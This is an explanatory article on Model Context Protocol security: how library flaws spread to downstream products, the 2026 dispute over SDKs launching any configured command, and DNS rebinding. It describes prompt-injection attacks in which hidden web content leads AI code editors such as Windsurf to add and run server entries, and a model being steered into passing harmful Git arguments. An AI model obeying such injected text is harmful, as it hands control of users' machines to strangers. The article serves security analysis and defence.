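# Security of the Model Context Protocol and how flaws in its shared software libraries spread

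## What the Model Context Protocol is and what its software libraries do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting applications that use large language models to outside tools and data, such as a company's files, a database or a code repository. The AI company Anthropic released it on November 25, 2024. It defines the format of the messages between an application and a tool, so any application that follows the standard can use any tool that also follows it. Most developers take the code for these messages from a software library instead of writing it themselves, so a mistake in the library is also in every product that includes it.

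MCP reduces the number of connectors needed to link applications to tools and data sources. Without it, every new data source needed its own custom connector, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With N applications and M tools, developers could end up writing N × M connectors, or 500 for ten applications and fifty tools. Under a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements its side once, for a total of 60 implementations.

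Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described the first working version on launch day, in which Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, started small programs on the user's own machine and exchanged messages with them. About a year later, SD Times listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and VS Code among the adopters, and counted more than 10,000 programs that offered tools through the protocol. On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body to look after MCP and two other projects. Its highest tier of members includes Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Anthropic said that the project's governance model would stay the same, with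 the maintainers in charge of technical decisions.

### One tool call from start to finish

In MCP, the *host* is the application a person uses, such as VS Code. A *server* is a program that offers something to the host through MCP, and a *tool* is a function on that server that the model can ask to run, such as a file search or a database query. The *client* is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, a host creates a separate client for each server. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server can read all of it or see into another server.

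Suppose a user asks a chat program whether to take an umbrella in Oslo. The host has already asked each server for its list of tools. Every entry has a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments that the tool accepts, and the host has put the combined list in front of the model. The model cannot run anything. It produces a request to use a particular tool with particular arguments, the host finds the client whose server offers that tool, and the client sends a message like this one, simplified here:

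```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo"}}}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, a general convention for one program to request that another run a function. The server runs its forecast function and returns a message with the same `id`, 7, and a `result` in place of the method. The client uses the `id` to match the reply to the request. The host then adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

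The request ID lets a client match each reply to one of its own requests. Each client picks its own IDs, often by counting up from zero or one, so two clients of the same server may well use the same ID at the same time. The server therefore can't tell from the ID alone which client should get a reply, so the server, or the library underneath it, has to keep track of that some other way.

### Who can reach a server

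The channel that carries the messages, called the *transport*, affects who can send them but not what they mean.

In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a process on the same machine. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client writes messages to the server's standard input, one per line, and reads the replies from its standard output. The server needs no network address, and ordinarily only the program that started it can talk to it, which protects it against outsiders. But starting a server means running a command on the user's machine, usually with all of the user's permissions, so anyone who can choose the command needs no further access.

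The HTTP transport uses web requests. The server runs independently, often on somebody else's computer, and can serve many clients at once. Anyone who can send a web request to its address can try to call it. Some HTTP servers run on the user's own machine and listen only on *localhost*, the address a computer uses to reach itself. Other machines cannot reach these servers, but a web browser on the same machine can. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check the `Origin` header, where a browser names the site that caused the request. The same page only recommends that servers authenticate their callers, and many do not. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that one in nine of the servers it scanned exposed something to callers who had not logged in.

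A server with many clients also has to track which requests belong together. The protocol used to do this with *sessions*. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the November 2025 version required a client to open a session before calling a tool over HTTP, and several copies of one server had to share a store of open sessions. The revision of July 28, 2026 removed sessions and made every request self-contained. But older software is still in use, and the official libraries adopt new revisions on their own schedules, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, so session-handling code is still in use too.

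### Logging in

Login to an MCP server is optional and uses OAuth, a standard that gives an application limited access to a service through a token instead of the user's password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth only to the HTTP transport, and a stdio server takes any credentials it needs from its environment on the local machine.

OAuth gives the job of checking the user to a login service, the *authorization server*, which may or may not belong to the same company as the MCP server. Leaving out some details, the sequence runs as follows:

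1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server with a client ID. Some applications also hold a *client secret*, a password that belongs to the application and not to the user. A program on users' own machines cannot really keep one, since anyone with a copy of the program could extract it.
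3. The client makes up a long random string and keeps it. It opens the login page in the user's browser and passes along a hash of the string, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. This is PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange.
4. The user logs in and agrees. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an *authorization code*, which is good for a short time.
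5. The client sends the authorization server the code and the random string, plus the client secret if it has one. The authorization server checks the string against the fingerprint and issues an *access token*.
6. The client attaches the token to every request that it sends to the MCP server, which must check that the token was meant for it and not for some other service.

What a thief can do depends on which of these items is stolen. PKCE makes an authorization code useless without the random string. A client secret lets the thief pose as the application. An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it until it expires. The client learns where to log in from the MCP server itself, in the first step, so a dishonest server can influence where the client sends everything that comes after, unless the client checks.

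### What an SDK takes off the developer's hands

A developer could write all of this code from the specification or use a software development kit (SDK), a library that already contains it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Ruby SDK* has a typical set of features. It builds both servers and clients, works over both transports, negotiates protocol versions, handles OAuth on either side, and supports progress reports, cancellation and the paging of long lists. To offer a weather tool, the developer writes the forecast function and gives it a name and a description. The SDK parses the incoming text, checks that it is a valid message, calls the function and returns the result with the right ID.

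This convenience also creates security risks. An SDK does nearly all its work on outside input, before any of the developer's own code runs. The developer also inherits the library's defaults, so if a library leaves a check off, a server built on it lacks that check unless the developer knows to turn it on.

The Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* page lists ten official SDKs: TypeScript, Python, C#, Go, Rust, Java, Ruby, Swift, PHP and Kotlin. The project ranks them in three tiers. According to its page on tiers, the first is for libraries that implement every non-experimental feature, the second for those that are actively maintained but still catching up, and the third for experimental, partial or specialised ones. TypeScript, Python, C#, Go and Rust are in the first tier, and Ruby has since joined them, according to the project's blog.

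The best figure for how many products rely on these libraries comes from *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), which collected 1,723 host applications from the code-sharing site GitHub and used a language model to sort them by how they communicate with servers. Of the 1,710 that the model could classify, 81.1% used an official SDK and 18.9% used a custom client. The sorting looks sound, since the researchers labelled 50 applications by hand and the model's labels matched theirs for every one it could classify. The sample includes only public repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), so it leaves out closed commercial products, and it covers hosts but not servers.

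Being in the 18.9% does not make an application safe. ChatMCP, one of the applications in the study, builds its JSON-RPC messages by hand. It doesn't inherit bugs from an official SDK's client code, but its developers have to get every detail right themselves, and fixes to the SDK don't help them. Unofficial libraries are an option between using an official SDK and writing the code by hand. Majeed and colleagues used a classifier when assembling their sample, and it labelled 522 repositories as SDKs.

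### How a product comes to contain a library, and how its makers hear of a flaw

Software that uses a library is *downstream* of it, and the library is one of its *dependencies*. A chat program that includes the MCP SDK for TypeScript depends on it directly. Often the chat program instead uses a framework for building agents, and the framework uses the SDK. The SDK is then a *transitive* dependency, and the chat program's developers may never have heard of it. *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) uses the term structural propagation to describe how a component's vulnerability passes to every product that depends on it, directly or indirectly. A program can inherit vulnerable code without being open to attack. For example, a program that uses only the client half of an SDK also contains the server half, including its flaws, but never runs it.

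Two files determine which version of a library a product contains. In the first, the developer lists the dependencies and gives each a *version range*, such as "1.6.0 or any later 1.x". Such ranges rely on semantic versioning, a numbering convention under which only a change in the first number may break existing code. The Ruby SDK has followed this convention since version 1.0, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. In the second file, the *lockfile*, the package manager (the program that downloads libraries) records the exact version it chose, so that everyone who builds the product gets the same code.

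Lockfiles make builds predictable, but they also delay fixes. Suppose a project accepts any 1.x version of an SDK and its lockfile records 1.31.0. If the maintainers fix a flaw in 1.32.0, the package manager will keep installing 1.31.0 until someone updates the lockfile. If the project gets the SDK through a framework whose own range excludes 1.32.0, its developers will generally have to wait for the framework to accept the new version or override the range themselves. A fix released only in 2.x will not reach a project that accepts only 1.x, even if someone updates the lockfile.

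Those version numbers come from a real case. Maintainers announce a flaw in an *advisory*, a notice that describes the problem, the affected versions and the fix. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), an article on a German AI site, compares five advisories that the TypeScript SDK project published on October 20, 2026. One concerns servers that accept access tokens issued for a different service, which the check in the last step of the login above is meant to prevent. The advisory rates the flaw Medium, and it affects the library's 1.x package from 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 and its 2.x server package from 2.0.0 to 2.2.0. The fixed versions are 1.32.0 and 2.3.0, but the developer must also change a setting after updating. Because this is an *opt-in fix*, a product can use the newest version and still have the flaw.

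CVE-2026-111771 is that flaw's identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that numbers vulnerabilities so that advisories, scanners and news reports can refer to the same one. A flaw's severity rating usually comes from CVSS, a scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. An analyst enters whether an attacker can work over a network, how hard the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's cooperation, and how badly the attack harms the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system. In the third version of CVSS, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High and scores of 9.0 or above as Critical. The score doesn't account for how many products contain the faulty code, so a flaw in a hobby project can get the same score as one in an SDK with thousands of users.

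Package managers do not record which MCP servers a host depends on. A host depends on its servers much as it does on its libraries, but it lists the servers in a separate configuration file. Majeed and colleagues found no standard name for that file. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appeared in 30.7% of the applications that used such a file. A scanner that reads the standard dependency files can therefore find the SDK inside a host but miss every server the host connects to.

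### Flaws in code and text that misleads a model

Much of the writing on MCP security concerns *prompt injection*. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If an attacker hides a sentence such as "forward this file to the following address" in a web page, an email or the description of a tool, a model that reads it may follow it as an instruction, even if the program is working correctly.

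A software flaw is an error in how a program handles its input, and it exists whether or not a model is involved. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, finds both software flaws and weaknesses that come from models being misled, because MCP connects a model's reasoning to the running of tools. Maintainers can correct a faulty check in a library and publish a new version, but nobody has a comparable patch for a model's tendency to be misled.

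The two do combine, most clearly in the official server for the version-control program Git. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes how versions before 2025.12.17 passed the arguments of certain tools to Git without checking them. With a suitable argument, an attacker could make Git do things that the tool didn't offer. The attacker could do this without connecting to the server, by injecting text that led the model to call the tool with that argument. The server should have treated the model's output as untrusted, because it crossed a *trust boundary*, the line across which a program must check what it receives instead of relying on it. After the fix, a misled model can still call the tool, but the server no longer passes the harmful argument to Git.

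A person might catch such a call before it runs if the host asks for approval, but 62.8% of the applications in Majeed and colleagues' sample ran an enabled tool without requiring anyone's approval.

He and his colleagues also give a first idea of how common the software flaws are. They searched the CVE catalogue for MCP entries up to February 2026 and found 119 records, most of them unrelated to the protocol because MCP also stands for things in chip packaging and the Linux kernel. They kept 24. Of these, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in SDKs, and 21 were rated High or Critical, though I would not rely heavily on these proportions.

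The sample is small and contains only what someone chose to disclose. The SDK label is also loose. Two of the five records concern the official TypeScript SDK, but another concerns Arcade MCP, which is not on the official list. SDK flaws merit separate attention because, as He and colleagues point out, one error in the TypeScript SDK passes to every project that depends on it.

Protocols similar to MCP include Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers hand tasks to each other, and the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents. Most of the public evidence on shared flaws is about MCP, probably because it has the most users and because so many of them rely on the same few libraries that a single finding is worth a researcher's time. Nobody has yet assembled a comparable set of records for the other protocols, so the long list of MCP vulnerabilities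 does not show that the others are safer.

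## Starting local servers from a configuration: the 2026 dispute over command execution

A host that uses the stdio transport has to know which program to start. It usually reads this from a configuration, where the entry for a weather server might look like this:

```json
{"mcpServers": {"weather": {"command": "python", "args": ["weather_server.py"]}}}
```

In a local server's configuration entry, the `command` field names a program and `args` lists what to pass to it. The entry can also set environment variables and the folder in which the program starts. In April 2026 the company OX Security published research on products that let outsiders fill in these fields and so run commands of their choice on the machine. OX blamed the official SDKs, which start whatever program an entry names. Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour, and several other companies gave similar answers.

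### How an entry becomes a running program

Before a host can use a stdio server's tools, it goes through these steps:

1. The host copies the entry into an object that the SDK defines. The Python SDK calls it `StdioServerParameters`.
2. The SDK asks the operating system to start the named program with the listed arguments.
3. The operating system starts the program, normally with the same permissions as the host.
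4. The client writes a first message to the program's standard input. Under older revisions of the protocol this is a request called `initialize`. Under the July 2026 revision, a client that supports both old and new servers should first send `server/discover`, according to the Model Context Protocol specification.
5. If the program answers with a valid MCP message, the client carries on. If it doesn't, the client reports an error.

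The client starts the program in step 3 but does not determine whether it is an MCP server until step 5. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that a command unrelated to MCP produces an error only after it has run. For example, a command to delete a folder would still succeed, even though the user would see a failed connection.

A client can find out whether a program supports MCP only by starting it, so the steps can't simply be put in a safer order. A check before launch would have to rely on something else, such as the program's name, its full command line or a signature on its file. Cantina, another security company, reproduced the launching code from the Python and TypeScript SDKs, and neither makes such a check. The TypeScript code does turn off the *shell*, a program that interprets typed commands and lets certain characters attach a second command to the first.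 This helps against an attacker who controls only part of an argument, but not against one who controls the `command` field.

Launching a local server from a configuration is dangerous when the command comes from someone who should not be able to run programs on the machine, such as a visitor to a website or the author of a web page that misleads an AI agent into editing the configuration. The launching step is harmless when a developer writes the command into the product's source code, because the SDK runs only the program the developer chose. A user who adds an entry on their own laptop also gains no new power, since they could type the same command into a terminal.

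Cantina lists three things that an attack needs: a component that launches programs, a way for untrusted input to reach it, and a launched program with enough permissions to do damage. The SDK always provides the component. The product's developers decide whether untrusted input can reach it, and the dispute is about how much the SDK should help them get that decision right.

### Web forms that accept a command

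OX's researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an application that uses language models to research a topic. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, GPT Researcher let users configure their own stdio server, and any command the researchers entered ran on the machine hosting the application, even when no MCP server started. They first suspected the adapter that connects GPT Researcher to MCP, which comes from LangChain, a framework for building language-model applications. They then traced the behaviour to the official SDK that the adapter is built on.

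They went on to look for the same pattern in other products. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* dates the start of the research to November 2025 and counts more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers before OX published on April 15, 2026. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms, according to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. (The first number in that title counts downloads of software packages and the second is an extrapolation, so neither is a count of machines that an attacker could take over.)

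OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the flaws into four families by how an attacker gets a command into the configuration. In the largest family, an application's settings page accepts any command from anyone who can use the page. LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows in a browser, is one of the worst cases because it gives anyone a session token without requiring a password. An attacker can use the token to add an MCP server, supplying a command and its arguments. LangFlow's `util.py` copies both into the SDK's `StdioServerParameters` without checking them. The SDK then runs the command with all the permissions of the LangFlow process.

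OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. LangFlow's developers designed it for local use, so the people who exposed it share the blame. Even flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that otherwise sides with OX, agrees. But LangFlow could have prevented exploitation by requiring a password or limiting which commands could run. OX reported the flaw on January 11, 2026, and says the maintainers did not acknowledge it directly until March 18.

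The other applications in this family differ in who can reach the form. LiteLLM, which gives programs a single connection to many model providers, requires a login. Bisheng does too, but anyone can register. Fay, a framework for digital characters, requires no login. GPT Researcher can be attacked on a user's own machine if the user opens a malicious web page. OX Security rates all of these flaws Critical despite the differences in access.

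LangChain's adapter shows how a wrapper library passes on the SDK's behaviour. A developer gives its `MultiServerMCPClient` class a command, arguments and the word "stdio". The code that Cantina reproduced raises an error if the command or the arguments are missing, and otherwise opens a stdio session with them without checking what the command does. According to OX Security, FastMCP, another library built around the SDK, works the same way.

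An application built on the adapter therefore runs the SDK's launcher as a transitive dependency. Its developers could find no mention of `StdioServerParameters` in their own code and conclude that they were unaffected. Cantina advises also searching for the adapter's class and the stdio setting, then tracing where each command comes from.

Removing the stdio option from a settings page doesn't protect an application if its backend still accepts stdio entries. Letta, a platform for building agents with long-term memory, offered only HTTP on its settings page for adding MCP servers, but OX read the source code and found that the backend accepted stdio entries too. The researchers logged in, started a connection test, changed the transport type in the outgoing request to stdio, and ran commands on Letta's production machines.

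DocsGPT, an assistant for searching documents, had the same flaw, and together they make up most of another of OX's families. OX's announcement calls the DocsGPT attack "MITM" (man-in-the-middle), which usually means intercepting somebody else's traffic. In this attack, the attackers change only their own request, which is much easier.

### Why a list of allowed programs failed

Flowise, another tool for building AI workflows, had tried to deal with the risk by accepting only certain programs in the command field and removing special characters from the input. Upsonic, an agent framework, also had a list of allowed programs, but OX got past the restrictions in both tools.

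The lists included `npx`, a program that comes with the JavaScript package manager npm and that many people use to start MCP servers. `npx` can download and run a package, and one of its options runs a command supplied as text. An attacker could therefore put `npx` in the command field, where Flowise's filter approved it by name, and put the real command in the arguments.

Blocking that option would not have solved the problem. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, argues in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (2026) that any list of approved programs fails if it includes `npx`, because `npx` exists to run arbitrary packages. An attacker could publish a package and have `npx` fetch it. Python, also on the lists, can run any program written in Python. A filter would have to approve the complete command line, including the package and its version,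 which would make it a list of approved servers rather than approved programs.

Both sides can use this case. flyingpenguin treats it as proof that developers cannot do what Anthropic asks of them, since Flowise tried to filter its input and failed. But the same bypass would work against a list of program names inside the SDK, one of the remedies OX proposed.

### Code editors and registries

In the remaining family, the attacker uses prompt injection rather than a settings page. A coding assistant may be able to edit the configuration file that lists its own MCP servers. If it can, the attacker gets it to add an entry, and the editor then starts the program named in that entry.

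OX Security demonstrated this in Windsurf, an AI code editor. In its account, the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a harmless-looking prompt from it. When Windsurf then requests the site, it receives different content that contains hidden instructions. Windsurf adds an entry to `mcp.json` without showing the user what will change, and immediately starts the program the entry specifies. OX calls this a zero-click attack. That is accurate for the final stage, since Windsurf never asks for approval, but the victim has already visited the site and copied the prompt.

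OX reported similar weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, all of which ask the user at least once before editing the file. Their makers do not consider this a vulnerability. OX says that users could approve an edit without knowing its contents, and VentureBeat argues that a click is not informed consent if the editor shows a file change without explaining that it will run a program. Editors can do more, as an earlier advisory from Cursor shows. Prompt injection had also let an attacker write a new MCP entry in Cursor, and according to Cantina, Cursor fixed this by stopping the agent from writing such files without approval.

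OX also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 public registries where developers look for MCP servers. Nine of them, including LobeHub and Cursor Directory, published it without a security review. According to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, GitHub rejected the entry and Cline did not respond.

OX's announcement lists the registries as its fourth family of attack, while its advisory lists the hidden stdio option in Letta and DocsGPT fourth. The Hacker News merged the two into one item, though they have little in common. The Letta flaw lets an outsider choose a command to run on somebody else's machine. In the registry case, users choose to install a program that turns out to be malicious, and no rule about how the SDK starts programs would make that program safe. The test is therefore good evidence of how registries review submissions, but it reveals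 almost nothing about the SDKs.

### Which products have a fix

The table below combines OX's advisory and announcement with VentureBeat's overview of May 1, 2026. "No fix named" means neither OX nor VentureBeat gives a fixed version, though some of these projects may have released one since.

| Product | CVE | How an attacker sets the command | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | None | Settings, with a token that anyone can get | Partial fix; all versions affected, according to OX |
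| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings without login, or a malicious web page | No fix named; 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, after login | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings | No fix named |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings, after login | No fix named; versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings | No fix named; 4.3.1 affected |
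| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings, after open registration | Patched, but no fixed version named |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | No fix named; official hosted service not affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings without login | Unconfirmed on May 1 |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments to an allowed program | Warning to users since 0.72.0; no block |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Arguments to an allowed program | Fix released; see below |
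| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Unconfirmed on May 1 |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request | Patched on the official site; 0.15.0 affected |
| Letta | None | Altered network request, after login | Patched on the official site; all released versions affected |

OX's announcement mistakenly lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, and The Hacker News repeated the error. The announcement's ten rows contain only nine different CVE numbers. OX's advisory gives Jaaz a separate number, CVE-2026-30616. The advisory also includes LangBot and Flowise, and lists twelve CVE numbers in total, plus three products that OX has not yet named.

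The advisory gives the affected Flowise versions as those *later* than 3.1.0, but the inequality sign is probably reversed. VentureBeat includes Flowise among the fixed products but also describes it as hardened with a confirmed bypass, so it is unclear whether the fix closes the route through `npx`. OX's announcement lists Bisheng as "Patched", but the advisory still lists all versions as affected and says an update will follow.

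Calling Letta and DocsGPT "patched" can mislead. Both companies fixed their own websites, which protected the customers there, but people who run the open-source versions on their own machines need a new release, which they must install themselves.

### The argument for expected behaviour

OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026. In a reply that flyingpenguin quotes from OX's full report, Anthropic said it believed that "this design does represent a secure default". Nearly everything known about Anthropic's position comes through OX. VentureBeat noted on May 1 that Anthropic had issued no public statement and had not answered its request for comment.

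In another reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That reasoning applies to a code editor that asks before it changes its configuration, but not to LangFlow, where the attacker is the only person who could approve the entry.

Others answered much as Anthropic did. Flyingpenguin quotes LangChain as saying that application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input, and FastMCP as pointing out that the MCP specification requires the transport to start a process. Cursor answered that the user must accept the edit, and Google called the problem in Gemini-CLI a known issue with no fix planned soon. OX Security also lists projects from Amazon and NVIDIA among those that rejected its report. Some vendors said they run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps it away from other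 users' data. OX accepts that this works but notes that an attacker could still use the machine for free computing, such as mining cryptocurrency.

flyingpenguin takes the similar answers as a sign of shallow thinking. They aren't five independent judgements, in any case. LangChain and FastMCP wrap the official SDK, and all of these projects follow the same specification, so their agreement adds little to Anthropic's own case.

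That case depends on where the trust boundary lies. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the SDK protects neither side of a stdio connection from the other. A malicious server can already run code on the machine because the user started it, and a malicious client already controls the server process it launched. The maintainers wrote "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in notes from a meeting on March 31, 2026, which Cantina quotes.

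This part of the policy deals with a client and a server that are already connected. In most of OX's cases, the attacker is a third party who supplies the command before any server exists. VentureBeat sets out an argument that does cover those cases, namely that anyone who can write to an MCP configuration is by definition authorised to run commands on that machine, so the SDK has nothing left to check.

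This argument holds fairly well on a laptop, where the operating system limits who can change the user's files, and people with that access can usually run programs anyway. In a web application, strangers can write the configuration through the settings page. The application writes the file on their behalf, so the operating system's file permissions can't separate them from the owner. The argument then holds only if the application keeps strangers out, which LangFlow did not do. AI agents weaken the argument on laptops too, since an agent that can edit the user's files may be following a stranger's instructions.

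The maintainers knew before OX's research that a configuration could carry a malicious command. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring clients that can install a local server with one click to show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user to approve it. The proposal is now a final standard. Delimarsky concedes that users may still approve a malicious command and that a skilled attacker can make one look legitimate.

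The consent rule would not have prevented most of OX's attacks. In LangFlow, the attacker is the user and would approve the consent dialog. In Windsurf, the agent edited the file directly instead of going through a one-click installation. Model Context Protocol's security guidance also recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal permissions. That would limit the damage in all of these cases, but each host has to implement it itself.

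Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise using stdio adapters with caution. According to VentureBeat, OX's researchers judged that the change fixed nothing. The update changed no code, so it could help only developers who read the policy.

### Critics of OX's framing

Hirschberg accepts that the CVEs are real and that the affected products had bugs. But he objects to calling the SDK's behaviour a critical flaw, because developers' tools have worked this way for years. Jupyter, a widely used data analysis program, starts whatever command and arguments a file lists, without checking them. Git runs scripts from a folder called `hooks`. VS Code can run a task when the user opens a folder. If a configuration field that names a command is a vulnerability, he argues, all of these tools are vulnerable too.

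His best example is CVE-2024-32002, a flaw in Git that let a malicious repository write a script into the `hooks` folder while a user was downloading the repository. Git then ran the script. The CVE concerned how the script got into the folder, and nobody proposed that Git stop running hooks. By the same reasoning, the fault in the MCP case would be in LangFlow's open settings page, not in the SDK's launcher.

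Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, reaches a similar conclusion from the products on OX's list, which are all hosts or programs that manage servers. His own MCP server never starts another server, so it has no command field for an outsider to set. This corrects OX's claim that the flaw affects any system running a vulnerable MCP implementation. Smimite also notes that the official Python SDK is absent from the list, but he means the half used to build servers. The code that starts servers is in the client half, and OX does name Anthropic's MCP code among the projects that rejected its report.

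The comparison with older tools is weaker than Hirschberg makes it. He credits MCP with requiring approval for each server and a restart of the client, as he says Claude Desktop and Cursor do. Windsurf required neither in OX's test, and the web applications have no equivalent. One of his examples, the package manager npm, even supports OX's case. It can run a script when it installs a package, also by design, and a worm called Shai-Hulud used this in 2025 to spread through more than 795 packages. Hirschberg recommends the rival package managers pnpm and Bun, which let such scripts run only for packages on a trusted list. So maintainers can restrict a long-accepted behaviour.

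Several participants in the debate have commercial interests in it. OX announced its research alongside new product features that detect this pattern in customers' code. ARMO and Cantina also sell security products, and flyingpenguin's author promotes a tool of his own. OX's interest may explain the size of its headline claim, but its findings about individual products have support from outside the company, since LiteLLM and others released fixes.

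### What a restriction in the SDKs would stop and what it would break

According to flyingpenguin, OX asked for three changes to how servers start: a list of permitted programs, a manifest of approved servers to replace free-form commands, and a flag that developers would have to set before using commands that can vary. It also wanted registries to require signed security information from each publisher. OX said a fix at the root would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users".

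Of OX's proposals, a list of permitted programs offers the least protection relative to what it would break. It would have stopped the simplest attacks on LangFlow and the other web forms, in which the attacker names a system program directly. But so many MCP servers start with Python or `npx` that a usable list would have to include both, and an attacker could then do what OX did to Flowise. The list would also block legitimate servers, because developers who write servers in Go or Rust usually ship them as programs with their own names, which the SDK could not list in advance.

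A manifest would give more protection. The developer or administrator would list each approved server with its complete command line, and users could only choose from that list. Cantina recommends the same design: the user selects an approved server's ID, and the application looks up the command. This would have stopped the attacks on the web forms, on Letta and on Flowise, provided that the forms could not add to the manifest. It would not have stopped the attack on Windsurf unless the editor also kept its agent from changing the manifest, since `mcp.json` is already a list of servers to start. The drawback is that users could no longer add any server they like, which GPT Researcher and LangFlow deliberately allowed. Desktop hosts would need to let users extend the list, and would have to protect that feature as well.

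Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told TechTalks that a flag could make the protocol safer without making it less useful. The SDK would block arbitrary commands by default, and a developer could allow them by setting an option whose name makes the danger clear. But the SDK receives the command as text, which doesn't show whether the developer wrote it into the code or a stranger typed it into a form. The SDK would therefore have to require the flag for every launch, or at least every launch outside some approved list. Almost any host that reads its servers from a configuration file would then have to set the flag.

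Once a developer had set the flag, the SDK would behave exactly as it does now. LangFlow would presumably have set it, since it is designed to let users add servers, and Flowise already knew about the danger. The flag would instead help developers who had never considered the risk, because they would see the warning while writing the code. Reviewers and scanning tools could also search for the flag. Nobody has measured how many developers it would help.

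Wrapper libraries could cancel even this benefit. If LangChain's adapter set the flag for every application to keep existing code working, the developers of those applications would never see it. To preserve the benefit, the adapter and any framework built on it would have to leave the choice to those developers.

OX's claim of instant protection is therefore wrong for all three proposals. A new SDK version reaches a product only when the product's developers update, and these changes would stop many hosts from starting their servers until the developers changed their own code. The opposing claim, that a restriction would break the transport or merely move the attack into the launched program, is right about a list of program names. It is much less convincing against a manifest, because an outsider could then choose only from servers that somebody has already approved.

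Hirschberg proposes a different remedy, modelled on direnv, a tool that loads settings when a developer enters a folder. The user approves a file once, and the tool stores a fingerprint of its contents. Any later edit changes the fingerprint, so the tool requests approval again. This would have stopped the new entry in Windsurf from running without a prompt. It would not protect a web form, where the attacker would give the approval. The web applications and the code editors need different protections, so a single change to the SDKs probably would not have been enough.

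But the number of teams that made the same mistake strongly supports OX's argument. OX's advisory lists earlier CVEs that other researchers had found independently, including ones in the chat program LibreChat and in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own debugging tool. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake. That goes a little far, since LangFlow would still have needed a password. Still, the repeated failures suggest that documentation alone was a poor way to tell developers that the `command` field gives control of the machine.

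The official SDKs had adopted neither a manifest nor a list of allowed commands by May 1, 2026, according to VentureBeat. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification still has the client launch the server as a process and does not restrict the command. It also recommends that a client restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so a client that did this after a failed first connection could run an attacker's command twice. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists the isolation of stdio processes among the topics it shares with the working group on transports. An individual SDK could add its own check, but the specification does not require one, so hosts still have to control who can write the command.

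## Web pages that can reach a local server: a protection left off by default

A web browser can connect to an HTTP server on the same computer, and it runs code from every site the user visits. Developers may still leave out the login on a server that runs only on localhost, because no other computer can connect to it. On December 2, 2025, advisories for the official TypeScript and Python SDKs described how a malicious website could use *DNS rebinding* to call the tools of such a server. Both SDKs already contained a check that stops the attack, but it was off by default.

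### Why a local server seems private

Browsers keep websites apart with the *same-origin policy*. An origin consists of a scheme (`http` or `https`), a host name and a port number, so `http://localhost:3000` and `https://news.example` are different origins. A script on a page can read replies from the page's own origin. It can also send certain simple requests to other origins, but the browser withholds the replies unless the other server permits access through response headers called CORS (Cross-Origin Resource Sharing).

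This policy gives MCP messages extra protection because they are JSON. Before sending JSON to another origin, a browser makes a separate request to check whether the receiving server allows it. If a script on `https://news.example` tries to call a tool at `http://localhost:3000` and the server does not allow it, the browser never sends the call.

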